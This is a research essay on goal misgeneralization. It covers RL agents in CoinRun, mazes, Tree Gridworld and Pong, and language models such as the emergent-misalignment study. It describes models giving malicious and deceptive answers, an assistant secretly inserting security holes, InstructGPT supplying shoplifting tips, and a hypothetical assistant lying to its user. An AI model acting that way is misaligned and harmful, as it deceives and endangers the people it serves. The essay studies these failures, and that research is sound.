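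For colour and shape, the objection is largely right. An agent that relies on the green grid can't see a red line on a black background, so it hardly makes sense to say that it chose the gem over the line. If the intended goal is to reach lines, Shah and colleagues' definition would make this a capability failure, however efficiently the agent walks to the gem, because it can't see the line. Langosco and colleagues' looser definition would still count it as goal misgeneralization.

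The findings about colour may also not extend far beyond these mazes. Ramanauskas and Şimşek point out that real images rarely contain pure colours, and that their maze may be too uniform for agents to learn anything general. They still expect agents with more complex vision to show real preferences between colour and shape. Brown and Young say their finding about shape reflects the kind of image network they used, and they trained each agent with only one seed.

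The objection is weaker for the CoinRun agent, whose actor and critic shared the layers that processed the image. If the image encoding alone determined the proxy, both should have learned the same one. The difference between them has to come from what each learned to do with the shared features.

The behavior of the mouse trained with cheese in a 5 × 5 region is also hard to explain by poor vision. Mini and colleagues replaced the values in its cheese-tracking channels with values from another maze. In their examples, the agent went to the cheese's location in that other maze if the location was near the top-right corner. If it was far from the corner, the agent ignored it, much as it often ignores real cheese there. The network had information about a cheese location in both cases but acted on it only in the first.

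A critic can correctly reply that all of this is still network design, but Langosco and colleagues had said that the outcome would depend mostly on the inductive biases of the network and its training method. The reply does limit what anyone can infer about other systems, since a very different network may not learn the same proxy as a small image network. The training task alone still didn't settle the result. Agent-3016 and Agent-3472 had the same network design, reward and kind of mazes, but they went to different objects when they had to choose between a green line and a yellow gem.

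## Can the learned goal be predicted from the training?

If goal misgeneralization results are unsurprising, someone who knows how an agent was trained should be able to predict which goal it will learn. The best attempt so far was right fairly often, but only for coloured shapes in small mazes and only after the researchers had watched many similar agents.

### Guessing the simplest goal

A natural guess is that an agent adopts the simplest goal that works in training. StefanHex and Julian_R (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, measure simplicity by how many of a network's weights it takes to encode a goal. In their example of a network with three weights, the settings that produce a goal form a surface if the goal fixes one weight and a line if it fixes two. A training method that stops at any setting that works is more likely to reach the simpler goal's surface than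 the other goal's line.

They apply the guess to three published examples:

- **CoinRun.** "Go to the end of the level" is simpler than "pick up the coin and go to the end of the level", and the agent went to the end.
- **Monster Gridworld.** At least three goals do well in the short training games: collect shields and apples, collect shields only while there are monsters, or collect exactly five shields and then apples. In the longer test the agent behaved most as if it had the first goal, which is the simplest.
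- **Tree Gridworld.** The agent earns reward for chopping trees, which grow back faster when more are standing, so it does best by always leaving seven or eight. At first it chops whatever it finds. Later it learns to chop only when more than six trees remain. The simpler behaviour came first, and the pattern seems to hold across 256 runs.

However, all three results were already known. In CoinRun, the longer goal contains the shorter one, so it could hardly have been the simpler of the two. But the designers wanted an agent that goes to the coin, and "go to the coin" is at least as short as "go to the end of the level". Whether the coin goal takes more weights depends on how hard it is for this network to recognize a coin, which StefanHex and Julian_R didn't measure. If the agent had gone for the coin, we could have explained that just as easily, since a small yellow disc looks simpler than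 the end of a level that is different every time.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that changing only the random seed can switch an agent's preference from colour to shape, so no fixed ranking of goals by simplicity can correctly predict the preference under both seeds. The finding is still compatible with a weaker guess, that simpler goals turn up more often. StefanHex and Julian_R suggested ways to test this, such as training a few hundred copies of a network and studying the spread of solutions, or scrambling random parts of a network to see whether complex goals break more easily. Neither had time to run the tests, and they presented their ideas as guesses.

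A commenter on *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* suspected that the order in which an agent learns things matters more, and recommended thinking about "kinetics rather than energetics". In chemistry, energetics concerns which end state is most stable, and kinetics concerns which one the reaction reaches fastest. In CoinRun, this would mean that running right starts to earn reward early in training, before the network can recognize coins, and that by the time it could learn about coins, there is little reward left to gain. Tree Gridworld fits this account as well as it fits the simplicity guess.

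The two ideas make different predictions about agents that have had earlier training. If only the simplicity of the final solution matters, two agents that end up equally good at the same task should tend to have the same goal, whatever they learned before. If the order of training matters, their goals should also depend on what they learned earlier.

### Coloured shapes in small mazes

Brown and Young trained agents to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in mazes of 8 × 8 squares. Reaching the object earns 1 point and ends the game, and every other step subtracts 0.1. Each game has a new maze, and the object and the agent start in random places, so location can't serve as a proxy for the object.

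During this training, "go to red things" and "go to crosses" are perfectly correlated, which is the situation the critic complains about. But besides showing that the agent picks one, Brown and Young try to predict which it will pick and how strongly.

Brown and Young used three training colours (black, red and blue) and four training shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring), which make 12 possible goal objects. They trained one agent on each object, then trained copies of each agent for a second stage, one copy on each of the eight red or black objects. That gave 12 one-stage agents and 96 two-stage agents, or 108 in all. For the modelling described below, they added agents that had trained with a distractor, a second object that has no effect on the reward, bringing the total to 298.

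In the test, each maze contained two objects. Brown and Young added a new colour (green) and two new shapes (a circle and a hollow diamond), so there were 24 possible objects and 276 pairs. Every agent played 100 games with every pair.

Brown and Young first tested whether the agents had consistent preferences. The training didn't require this, since the agents had never had to choose between two rewarding objects. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, much like a chess player's rating, and assumed that the chance of the agent picking object A over object B depends only on the difference between their scores. They calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs. In the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted the favourite 89.73% of the time.

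This number measures how well an agent's choices predict its other choices, not how well the training predicts them. An agent that prefers red crosses to blue rings and blue rings to green circles will usually prefer red crosses to green circles too, so the agents weren't simply behaving erratically when they met unfamiliar pairs.

The preferences showed several patterns:

- **Shape usually outweighed colour.** The cross had the strongest influence of any shape. Black had the weakest influence of the training features, perhaps because the maze walls are also black. There were exceptions, though. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, but one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and cared only a little about diamonds.
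- **Early goals persisted.** An agent trained first on a blue object and then on a red cross still had strong preferences for blue and for the first object's shape. It had stopped earning anything for them 3 million training steps earlier.
- **Shared features blocked new ones.** If an agent had already trained on another red object, then training it on a red cross mostly strengthened its preference for red. It came to value crosses much less than an agent that had trained on the red cross from the start.

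The last pattern has a well-known counterpart in psychology. Once an animal has learned that a light signals food, it learns little about a sound that later accompanies the light, because the light already predicts the food. Brown and Young also compare their result with gradient starvation, in which the features a network learns easily keep it from learning others.

Agents whose last stage of training was identical, and whose goal object was the same red cross, learned different goals. A rule that picked the simplest goal compatible with the latest reward would have predicted the same goal for all of them.

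### Latent policy gradients

To predict these preferences, Brown and Young replace the real network, which has 4.8 million weights, with a toy version that has ten adjustable numbers. They put the toy version through the same sequence of goals and see what it ends up valuing. They call the method latent policy gradients. ("Latent" means that the ten numbers are hidden quantities which the researchers infer from behaviour, and a policy gradient is a small change to a policy that increases its expected reward.)

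It works like this:

1. **List the features.** Each object gets a list φ of ten entries, one for each of the four colours and six shapes. An entry is 1 if the object has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. A red cross has a 1 for red, a 1 for cross and eight zeros.
2. **Work out the object's value.** The ten adjustable numbers form a list *w*. The value of an object is *v* = φ · *Sw*, where *S* is a grid of numbers called the saliency matrix. The numbers on its diagonal mostly determine how quickly an agent comes to value each feature. The others allow training on one feature to change the value of another.
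3. **Turn values into choices.** If the two objects in a maze have values *a* and *b*, the chance of reaching the first is eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ + 1). This is a softmax, a standard way to turn scores into probabilities. The 1 stands for reaching neither object, which has a value of zero.
4. **Simulate the training.** The method adjusts *w* in 100 small steps to make the agent more likely to reach the goal object. A parameter τ keeps this from going on for ever, since real agents don't reach their goal every time. Without a distractor, the adjustment stops once the goal object has a value of 1/τ.
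5. **Carry on from there.** If there is a second stage, it starts with the *w* that the first stage produced.

For a stage without a distractor, Brown and Young show that the steps lead approximately to this result:

*w*(new) = *w*(old) + [(1/τ − φ · *Sw*(old)) / |*S*ᵀφ|²] × *S*ᵀφ

The numerator is the gap between the value the goal object should have and the value it already has. The list *S*ᵀφ, where *S*ᵀ is *S* with its rows and columns swapped, determines how the change that closes this gap is divided among the features. The formula moves *w* to the nearest point where the goal object has the right value, an operation called projection. If the object already has the right value, *w* stays the same.

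A small example shows that this last fact is enough to produce blocking. Suppose that only two features, red and cross, can have value. Let *S* be diagonal, with entries 1 for red and 2 for cross. Let τ be 0.5, so that training stops when the goal object has a value of 2, and let *w* start at (0, 0).

An agent trains on a red cross, so φ is (1, 1) and *S*ᵀφ is (1, 2). The squared length of (1, 2) is 1 + 4 = 5, and the gap is 2, so the new *w* is 2/5 × (1, 2) = (0.4, 0.8). Red is worth 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 and cross is worth 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. These add up to 2, as they should, and cross accounts for four fifths of the total.

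Suppose instead that an agent trains on a red ring first. The ring shape doesn't count here, so red gets the full value of 2. The red cross is then already worth 2 when the agent moves on to it, so the gap is zero and the agent learns nothing about crosses.

The table gives the results for four training histories, each followed by a test in which the agent chooses between a red ring and a blue cross.

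| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Goes to red ring | Goes to blue cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.4 | 1.6 | 20% | 67% |
| Red ring, then red cross | 2 | 0 | 79% | 11% |
| Red cross, then red ring | 2 | 1.6 | 55% | 37% |
| Red ring, then blue cross | 2 | 2 | 47% | 47% |

(In the remaining games the agent reaches neither.)

The second and third agents trained on the same two objects in opposite orders and ended up with different preferences. The fourth agent shows why early goals persist. Training on the blue cross adds value to crosses but takes none away from red. In the full model, the ring shape would also gain some value in the first stage, so red would be worth less than 2 and the blocking would be partial, as Brown and Young saw in the real agents.

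Brown and Young fit the numbers in *S*, along with τ and the starting value of *w*, to the choices of real agents rather than deriving them from theory. They fit 57 numbers in total. From the fitted matrix they calculate how strongly each feature drives generalization. The cross scores 8.9, the ring and the plus 6.1 each, blue 4.8, red 4.5 and the diamond 3.5. If *w* starts at zero, these scores imply that an agent trained on a red cross puts about 67% of the value on cross and 33% on red, while one trained on a red diamond puts about 44% on diamond and 56% on red. So the model reproduces both the "shape beats colour" rule and its exception.

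### How good are the predictions?

A model with 57 parameters might match the agents it was fitted to and fail on others. The most demanding check was to fit the model only to agents trained in one stage, so that the data included no change of goal, and then predict the preferences of agents trained in two stages.

Brown and Young used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the predicted probabilities were from what the agents did, where zero would be perfect. They ran the same check on several cut-down versions of the model.

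| Model, fitted to one-stage agents | Error on two-stage agents |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.202 |
| Training on one feature never directly affects another | 0.207 |
| Looks only at the last stage | 0.264 |
| Gives all three outcomes equal chances | 0.378 |

The full model had about half the error of blind guessing on a kind of training not included in the data it was fitted to. Similarly, a model fitted only to agents without distractors predicted the agents with distractors about as accurately as a model fitted to all the data. This second result is relevant to the earlier question about imperfect proxies, because a distractor can make one feature less reliable than another. If an agent must reach a red cross and the maze also contains a red ring, going to red things no longer works reliably.

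When Brown and Young fitted the model to all the agents, it correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of clear-cut cases. Accuracy fell to 79.03% when they excluded games in which the agent reached neither object. The second figure is probably the fairer comparison with the 89.73% from the agents' own scores, and even that figure was calculated on the same data used to fit the model. An agent's training is therefore a good guide to its preferences, though not as good as its observed behavior.

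The results only partly support the commenter who favoured kinetics. An agent's history matters, since the version that uses only the last stage does much worse than the others. But the version that includes the goals without their order does nearly as well as the full model, and with all the data the difference almost disappears (0.153 against 0.151). Brown and Young conclude that order has a real but fairly small effect, and that their model may not capture it fully. The commenter was also thinking of what a network learns first within a single run, which this experiment didn't vary.

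This success may not carry over to other settings, because Brown and Young used one kind of network, one training method and one kind of maze, with at most two stages. They note that much longer training might make both the strong features and the early goals less important. They also trained each agent with a single random seed. They argue that having so many similar training histories partly makes up for this, and for average patterns it probably does. But the model makes one prediction per history, so it would predict the same preference for two agents that differ only in their seeds, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek found such pairs with opposite preferences. Without repeated runs, nobody can tell how much of the remaining error comes from flaws in the model and how much from random variation between seeds.

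The biggest limitation is probably that prediction requires a list of the features an agent could come to value. Brown and Young had one because they built every object from a colour and a shape, which gave ten possible features. Nobody has such a list for CoinRun. A list of only "coin" and "end of level" would have missed "move right", which the acting part of that agent seems to have learned. Dorn and colleagues often could not explain which goal their agents learned. They suggest that it depends on subtle features of the environment, which are the ones a designer is least likely to list.

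### Forecasts about the cheese

People can also make predictions without a formal model. Before Alex Turner's team published its study of the maze network trained with cheese in the top-right 5 × 5 region, Turner posted *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* under his forum name, TurnTrout, and invited readers to predict what the study would find. He especially invited anyone who might later want to say "I knew this would happen". He described the network and its training, and promised to share the results whether or not they were impressive.

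Several readers posted forecasts. The team's promised retrospective comparing predictions with results doesn't seem to have appeared, but many of the forecasts can be checked against what the team published.

Most forecasters expected the agent to show some mixture of heading for the top right and heading for nearby cheese, which is roughly what it does. They were less accurate about when it would do each. Two expected the agent to go to cheese within a certain distance and ignore it beyond that, and one suggested that the limit might be five squares. Peli Grietzer, who did the team's statistics, found in a follow-up analysis that the effect of distance was fairly smooth. Another forecaster came closer, predicting that the chance of reaching the cheese would fall steadily as the cheese moved away from the 5 × 5 region.

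One reader gave probabilities for a detailed list of factors that might make the agent more likely to take the cheese, each with the others held constant. (The decision square is the fork between the cheese and the corner.)

| Cheese is more likely if... | Forecast | What the team found |
|---|---|---|
| it is near the top-right square in a straight line | 90% | Yes, the strongest factor |
| it is few steps from the top-right square | 92% | No separate effect that held up |
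| it is few steps from the decision square | 73% | Yes |
| it is near the decision square in a straight line | 70% | Weak evidence |
| the decision square is near the top-right square in a straight line | 35% | No separate effect that held up |

The reader predicted fairly well, with one confident miss, and did better than the team on the last factor. Mini and colleagues had expected the agent to favour cheese when the decision square was near the corner, because that resembles the training mazes. Their first analysis found the opposite, which confused them. Peli later concluded that the effect was a statistical artifact. On its own, the distance between the decision square and the corner predicted the agent's choice slightly worse than always guessing "cheese".

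The team's own theory, shard theory, led it to predict that straight-line distance to the cheese would matter as well as the number of steps. This was the theory's most distinctive prediction about behaviour, but the evidence for it is weak.

TurnTrout also asked whether the network would have a single goal, several goals that depend on the situation, or "something else weirder". Of the five forecasters who gave a probability for a single goal, four said 10% or less and one said 80%. The team agreed with the majority. But it had expected one goal for cheese and another for the corner, and later admitted that the agent's goals were richer than that. As one forecaster pointed out at the time, whether this counts as "several goals" or "something weirder" depends on how the terms are defined.

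The exercise has two gaps as evidence on whether such results are surprising. The forecasters were not asked how often the agent would choose the cheese overall, so we don't know whether the actual figure of around 70% would have surprised them. They also had more to go on than the training, since they could read the original paper on these agents and one had already talked to the team about its results.

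Another commenter proposed improving forecasts by having forecasters write down what they expect if a particular assumption holds and if it fails. Otherwise, someone whose forecast turns out wrong can explain the error away and keep the assumption. Writing down both expectations would also help with the simplicity guess.

### Unsurprising for a different reason

If these methods improved until they could predict which goal an agent would learn from any training, goal misgeneralization would not surprise anyone who used them. They would expect it the way astronomers expect an eclipse, because of a theory that could have been wrong but has passed many tests. The critic might feel vindicated, but the failures would be predictable from that theory rather than unsurprising by construction.

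The training design can't replace such a theory. When an agent is trained to reach a red diamond, the design guarantees only that going for red and going for diamonds earn the same reward. The prediction that the agent will mostly go for red comes from the saliency matrix, which is based on the observed behavior of trained agents. Calling such results obvious in advance therefore requires the same kind of experiments that the criticism dismisses.

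The better experimenters can predict the learned goal, the less a new demonstration of goal misgeneralization adds. If they can't predict it, each result is informative, but it does little to help a designer who has to decide whether a particular training run is safe.

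## Does the ambiguity arise when nobody builds it in?

Designers sometimes make two goals indistinguishable during training without meaning to, as in CoinRun. The coins were already at the end of every training level, so a critic who thinks the experimenters put them there is mistaken.

### Who put the coin at the end?

The ambiguity between getting the coin and reaching the end of the level has been in CoinRun since OpenAI researchers created the game in 2018, more than two years before anyone used it to study goal misgeneralization. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* describes the original game, in which the character starts at the far left and the coin is at the far right. The researchers wanted to know whether agents that do well on their training levels also do well on new ones. They drew both sets of levels from the same generator, so the coin was at the end in both.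 An agent that had learned only to reach the end could have scored very well on this test of generalization.

The designers could easily have separated the two goals. The same paper introduces a harder game, CoinRun-Platforms, with several coins scattered at random over the platforms. An agent has to explore and sometimes retrace its steps, so one that only ran right would miss many coins. In the simpler game, the designers apparently had no reason to think about where the coin was.

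Langosco and colleagues trained their main CoinRun agent on the usual layout and moved the coin only in testing. The agent from Hilton's earlier study of vision in CoinRun agents, which wasn't about goal misgeneralization, also ran past moved coins. Other agents trained on the standard game may well have had the same flaw without anyone noticing.

The critic is right that the experimenters created the tie between the cheese and the corner in the first maze experiment. The standard maze game puts the cheese at a random spot, but Langosco and colleagues moved it to the top-right corner for training, to carry out an idea of Hubinger's.

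Even with CoinRun, the experimenters chose the game, presumably because its layout suited their test. A game chosen for its tie can show that such ties occur but not how many games have one. This tie was also easy to remove. When Shah and colleagues trained agents with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level, the agents learned to collect coins anywhere in the level. (Varying the cheese's position within one corner of the maze helped much less.)

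### The opponent in Pong

A similar accident occurs in the Atari version of Pong, a table-tennis game that researchers often use to train agents. The computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height.

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), a trained Pong agent completely outplayed its opponent but couldn't return the ball once the researchers hid the opponent from view. Maps of which parts of the screen influenced the agent's decisions had highlighted the ball and both paddles, so an observer would probably have concluded that the agent was playing as intended. *HackAtari* (2024) cites this case alongside CoinRun as an example of a misaligned agent.

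Pong is good evidence that the ambiguity arises by accident, but weaker evidence that the agent learned the wrong goal. The agent's later inability to return the ball looks more like a capability failure. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) describes the agent as using the opponent's paddle to estimate where the ball is. If so, it has a poor way of locating the ball but may still be trying to return it.

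### The agent that follows its partner

The best case for the experimenters is the agent that followed its partner to the wrong spheres. It came from a DeepMind project on cultural transmission, which here means learning from another player by watching it. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, explain that the correct order of the spheres repeats and changes from game to game, and that nobody tells it to the agent. The agent scores as follows:

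- It gains 1 point for entering the next sphere in the correct order. The first sphere always counts as correct.
- It loses 1 point for entering a wrong sphere, and then continues as if it had started there.
- It gets nothing for re-entering the sphere it has just left.

Five spheres allow 24 repeating orders, and a random guess is right one time in 12 because the reverse of the correct order also counts. Bhoopchand and colleagues gave the agent a partner, a scripted bot, so that it wouldn't have to guess. The bot came and went during a game, so the agent also had to remember what it had seen. The agent earned points only for its own visits to the spheres, never for following the bot, although its training included a separate exercise in predicting where the bot was.

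In the test by Shah and colleagues, the partner was an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next, and it stayed in the game throughout. The agent scored far worse than random movement. Missing information can't explain this, because the agent observed its past reward and so had evidence of its mistakes as it made them. Shah and colleagues would have wanted the agent to follow the partner at first, notice the penalty and then try other orders.

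Lack of skill is a poor explanation for the whole failure. Bhoopchand and colleagues do show an episode without a partner in which the agent couldn't solve the task. But in another episode, the partner demonstrated the correct order for 900 steps and then disappeared, and the agent carried on correctly from memory. When the partner instead switched to a wrong order after 900 steps, the agent followed it, though it could evidently have stayed on the correct route.

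### How wild is "in the wild"?

Shah and colleagues describe this example as found "in the wild" because nobody had set up the training to produce it. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) also call it behaviour "that we didn't design" in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*. Edward Hughes, who had helped build the agent, brought it to their attention.

The label is accurate for the wrong goal but less accurate for the agent's dependence on its partner, which its builders wanted and worked to preserve. In a small, flat world, an agent with much the same training learned first to follow the partner, then to remember the route, and finally to work out the order by experiment without the partner. For their best agent, Bhoopchand and colleagues made the worlds harder as it improved so that it would keep learning from the partner. This kept it from reaching the final, independent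 stage, where it might have learned to cope with a bad partner.

The bad partner was deliberate, like the moved coin. Bhoopchand and colleagues used wrong demonstrations to check that the agent was copying, since it might have found the right spheres by itself but could only have got its partner's mistakes from the partner. The journal version, *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023), presents the agent following a wrong demonstration as evidence that information passes from partner to agent, and later as a safety problem.

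In both versions, they call the failure "unsurprising", because the agent had met only near-perfect experts in training. This is very close to the criticism of CoinRun, and it comes from the people who built the agent in the least artificial of Shah and colleagues' examples. So a result can be unsurprising even if nobody built it in. Once the builders had seen the failure, they could explain it easily, and they suggested training with varied partners, including noisy ones and ones with other aims. But they had not done so for this agent, and designers of other systems may not think to run the test that reveals the problem.

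### Clearing the forest

In the experiments so far, a person chose the moment when the two goals came apart. In Tree Gridworld, the tree-chopping game, the agent brings that moment about by getting better at its job. The game starts with ten trees on a grid of 10 × 10 squares, and nobody resets the grid while the agent learns. When *n* trees are standing and *n* is less than ten, the chance that a new one appears is

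*r* = max(0.000001, 0.3 × log(1 + *n*) / log(11))

| Trees standing | Chance of a new tree at each step |
|---|---|
| 9 | 29% |
| 6 | 24% |
| 3 | 17% |
| 1 | 9% |
| 0 | 0.0001% |

The chance of a new tree growing falls gradually as trees disappear, then drops to almost zero when the last one is gone. A grid with no trees stays that way for a million steps on average.

At first the agent moved at random and rarely chopped anything, so the grid was nearly always full of trees. "Chop as fast as possible" and "chop only as fast as the trees can grow back" both called for more chopping, because the agent was not yet skilled enough to thin the forest. Once it could thin the forest, it went on chopping even when only one to three trees were left, and most of the 256 copies of the grid lost all their trees. The agent then got almost no reward for a long time before it learned to chop less. When Shah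 and colleagues set the minimum chance of regrowth to zero, the trees never returned and the agent could not recover.

Shah's team chose the sudden drop at the bottom of the table, and a critic can reply that they designed this forest to show the failure. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the drop, because an agent that improves will often reach situations it was previously too clumsy to reach, and its earlier rewards may provide little information about how to act there.

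It is less clear that the agent had a wrong goal. An agent that is still learning may not have learned restraint yet, and in the ordinary version the reward eventually corrected it. Shah and colleagues treat everything the agent has experienced so far as training and whatever comes next as the test. On that view, any mistake a learner makes while competently doing what used to work could count as goal misgeneralization, which is a rather broad use of the term.

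### Wrong goal or wrong reward?

Shah and colleagues' other naturally occurring example is InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When a user asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, its suggestions included wrapping food in aluminium foil and switching bar codes.

Shah and colleagues speculate that OpenAI had trained the model mostly on innocent questions. An informative answer to an innocent question is also harmless, so "give an informative answer" and "give an informative answer unless it would do harm" would have earned the same reward. If so, the ambiguity arose by accident in a product people used.

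The labelling instructions suggest another explanation. OpenAI had people judge the model's answers, and their judgments determined the reward. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI told these labellers to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when they labelled the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. If the labellers in training preferred shoplifting tips to a refusal, the model learned to do what it was rewarded for, and the fault lay in the reward.

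Shah's team asked the InstructGPT researchers about this. One guessed that the ratings for such answers were noisy, with some labellers preferring the harmful answer and others marking it down. The team then proposed that if the labellers would have preferred a polite refusal, the case is goal misgeneralization, and otherwise the reward was wrong.

Noisy ratings make even this test hard to apply. If half the labellers would have preferred a refusal and half the tips, the average reward would favour neither. The two goals would then be tied, but there would be no clearly correct reward to judge the model against. Shah and colleagues call InstructGPT only a "possible" example, which leaves the partner-following agent as their one firm case where nobody built in the ambiguity. They also expected such cases to become harder to classify as systems grow more complicated, and more of them have appeared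 in language models since 2025.

### Rulers, headers and snow

Programs that sort pictures or texts into categories have produced many accidental ties. Shah and colleagues collect several from other people's research. One program for classifying photographs of skin lesions was more likely to label a lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler, presumably because doctors tend to measure the lesions that worry them. Another, for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, was more likely to report it in images from hospitals with sicker patients.

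A well-known classifier that identified wolves by the snow behind them made the same kind of mistake, but researchers trained it to do so deliberately. For *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), they picked 20 photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier called an animal a wolf if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture. The researchers wanted to find out whether people could spot the flaw. Because they built in the ambiguity, this example isn't evidence that it arises by itself.

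The same paper has a better example, from a widely used collection of internet newsgroup posts. A program learned to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it was right on 94.0% of other posts from the collection. On websites split equally between the two subjects, it was right only 57.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The posts contained clues such as header lines and authors' names, which predicted the subject within the collection but not elsewhere.

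After the researchers removed many of these clues, a new version scored 88.6% on the posts and 69.0% on the websites. A team that chose between the two versions by their scores on the posts would have picked the one that did worse on the websites. The researchers say that many people in the field had "unwittingly published" classifiers with this kind of problem.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) argues that some demonstrations of goal misgeneralization rely on obvious and crude differences between training and test, and so provide no evidence about more realistic settings. Moving all the cheese out of one corner is that kind of difference. But using an X-ray program at a different hospital, or a text classifier on a different website, is a change that happens in ordinary use.

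The review also suggests that, in real-world settings, a wrong goal may often lead to capability failure. The religion classifier fits this pattern, since it did little better than chance on the websites. Langosco and colleagues note that goal failures are hard to distinguish from capability failures in programs that only attach labels. A program that detects rulers is good at detecting them, but it doesn't seek them out as the CoinRun agent seeks the end of the level. The classifiers therefore show that people often leave ties in their data by mistake, but not that the result is usually a competent agent with the wrong goal.

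### Features that never vary

We should also generally expect accidental ties because some features never vary in training. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she usually met her friends in restaurants. "Book what Alice prefers" and "book a restaurant" would have given the same results. During the pandemic, Alice asks for a video call, and the assistant tries to talk her into a restaurant by falsely telling her that vaccinated people can't catch COVID.

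The absence of a pandemic was a fixed feature of this assistant's training. Shah and colleagues mention two other such features, the absence of a major world war and the low price of clean water in developed countries. They add that with many powerful AI systems in use, a change in one such feature could make a few systems fail, which would change the world further and make others fail too. This chain of failures is speculation, and the assistant is a hypothetical example.

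The core of the argument isn't speculative, because designers can't vary everything and so can't remove every tie. But such ties exist whether or not an agent turns out fine, as with the maze agents. Experiments are needed to find out how often networks come to depend on a fixed feature.

### A count that nobody seems to have made

Shah and colleagues' proposal to measure the fraction of fixed features that lead to goal misgeneralization would address this question directly. For an agent trained on the standard CoinRun game, the work might go like this:

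1. List the features that never change in training, such as the coin's place, the number of coins and the starting point.
2. Change one feature at a time in the test, and check that the agent could still reach the intended goal.
3. Record whether the agent succeeds, breaks down or competently does something else.
4. Divide the number of features with the last outcome by the number on the list.

Suppose the list has 40 features, and changing 28 of them makes no difference, changing 9 makes the agent break down, and changing 3 leads it to pursue a wrong goal. The fraction is then 3/40, or 7.5%. Even if the 40 were a random sample of all the fixed features, the true fraction could be anywhere from about 2% to 20%.

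The listed features wouldn't be a random sample, though, because researchers can list only the ones they have noticed. It is also unclear what counts as one feature. "The coin is at the end" could be one entry or three (the coin is on the right, it is next to a wall, and it is far from the start). Splitting it up would change the fraction even though the agent stayed the same.

A designer would also need to know how often each feature changes in use. Three risky features that each changed in one game in 1,000 would affect at most 0.3% of games, while a single feature that changed in every second game would affect half. People who only run the standard CoinRun game lose nothing if their agent heads for the end of the level rather than the coin.

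The modified Atari games come closest to such a count. *HackAtari* offers 50 variations on 16 games, none of which was designed to study goal misgeneralization. It changes a game by altering its memory while it runs. In one variation of Pong, for example, the opponent stands still after returning the ball. Most of the changes make the game simpler, so an agent that had learned the intended task should cope with them.

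However, the stated aim of *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* is to show that agents "consistently learn misaligned policies", where "misaligned" means relying on shortcuts. An agent that relies on a shortcut can break down without it, as the Pong agent did when its opponent was hidden. A failure rate across these variations would count both such breakdowns and the competent pursuit of a wrong goal.

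DeepMind also keeps a public spreadsheet to which anyone can submit examples of goal misgeneralization. Researchers could use it to find what accidental cases have in common, but it lists only failures, so it can't show how common they are.

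## Have language models generalized in ways researchers did not foresee?

Language models have generalized in a way researchers did not foresee in at least one case. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues reported that a language model they had trained to write insecure code also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Before announcing the result, they collected opinions from researchers who hadn't heard of it, and these researchers judged it highly surprising. Nobody seems to have collected such opinions about CoinRun, so people could only say afterwards what they would have expected.

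### Training on insecure code

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on about 6,000 exchanges in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with an undisclosed security hole. Afterwards, the model sometimes gave malicious advice or acted deceptively. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports that the model also suggested self-harm and expressed racist and sexist views.

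At least two lessons, "write insecure code" and "harm the user", fit the training examples equally well. Both lead to the same code, and they lead to different answers only when someone asks about something other than code.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on other data for comparison, and *Follow the Gradient* (2026) and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Emergent Misalignment*, summarize the results:

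| Training | Malicious answers on other topics? |
|---|---|
| Insecure code that the user didn't ask for | Yes |
| Secure code | No |
| Insecure code requested for educational purposes | No |
| Going along with harmful requests | No |

The model trained on the educational examples is the most informative comparison. It also learned to write insecure code, so the security holes alone can't explain the malicious answers. It seems to matter that the assistant added the holes without telling a user who hadn't asked for them.

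The size of the effect varies widely. On eight questions selected by Betley and colleagues, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and the original GPT-4o gave none. On a larger set of questions fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, reached only about 5% on the selected questions. The version of the paper published in *Nature* in January 2026 reports rates as high as 50%. Evans, a co-author, describes a stronger effect in the newer GPT-4.1 in the talk *Emergent Misalignment*.

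The lower rates are hard to interpret. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, fine-tuned a small Llama model on harmless but odd material. Of its coherent answers, 5.88% were misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences and 4.52% after training on scatological themes. So a rate of 5% may show only that unusual training disrupts a model. Gupta and colleagues also rescored one set of answers, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9% depending on the judge model and whether scores exactly on the threshold counted. GPT-4o's 20% is well above both rates from the harmless material, though the models and judges differ.

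### What researchers expected

Before publishing, Betley's team showed researchers a long list that mixed the real results with other plausible experiments and outcomes, and asked how surprising each one would be. According to the announcement quoted by Boing Boing (2025), the researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility towards humans. Owain Evans told 80,000 Hours that he wasn't aware of any theory or conceptual argument that had predicted this kind of generalization.

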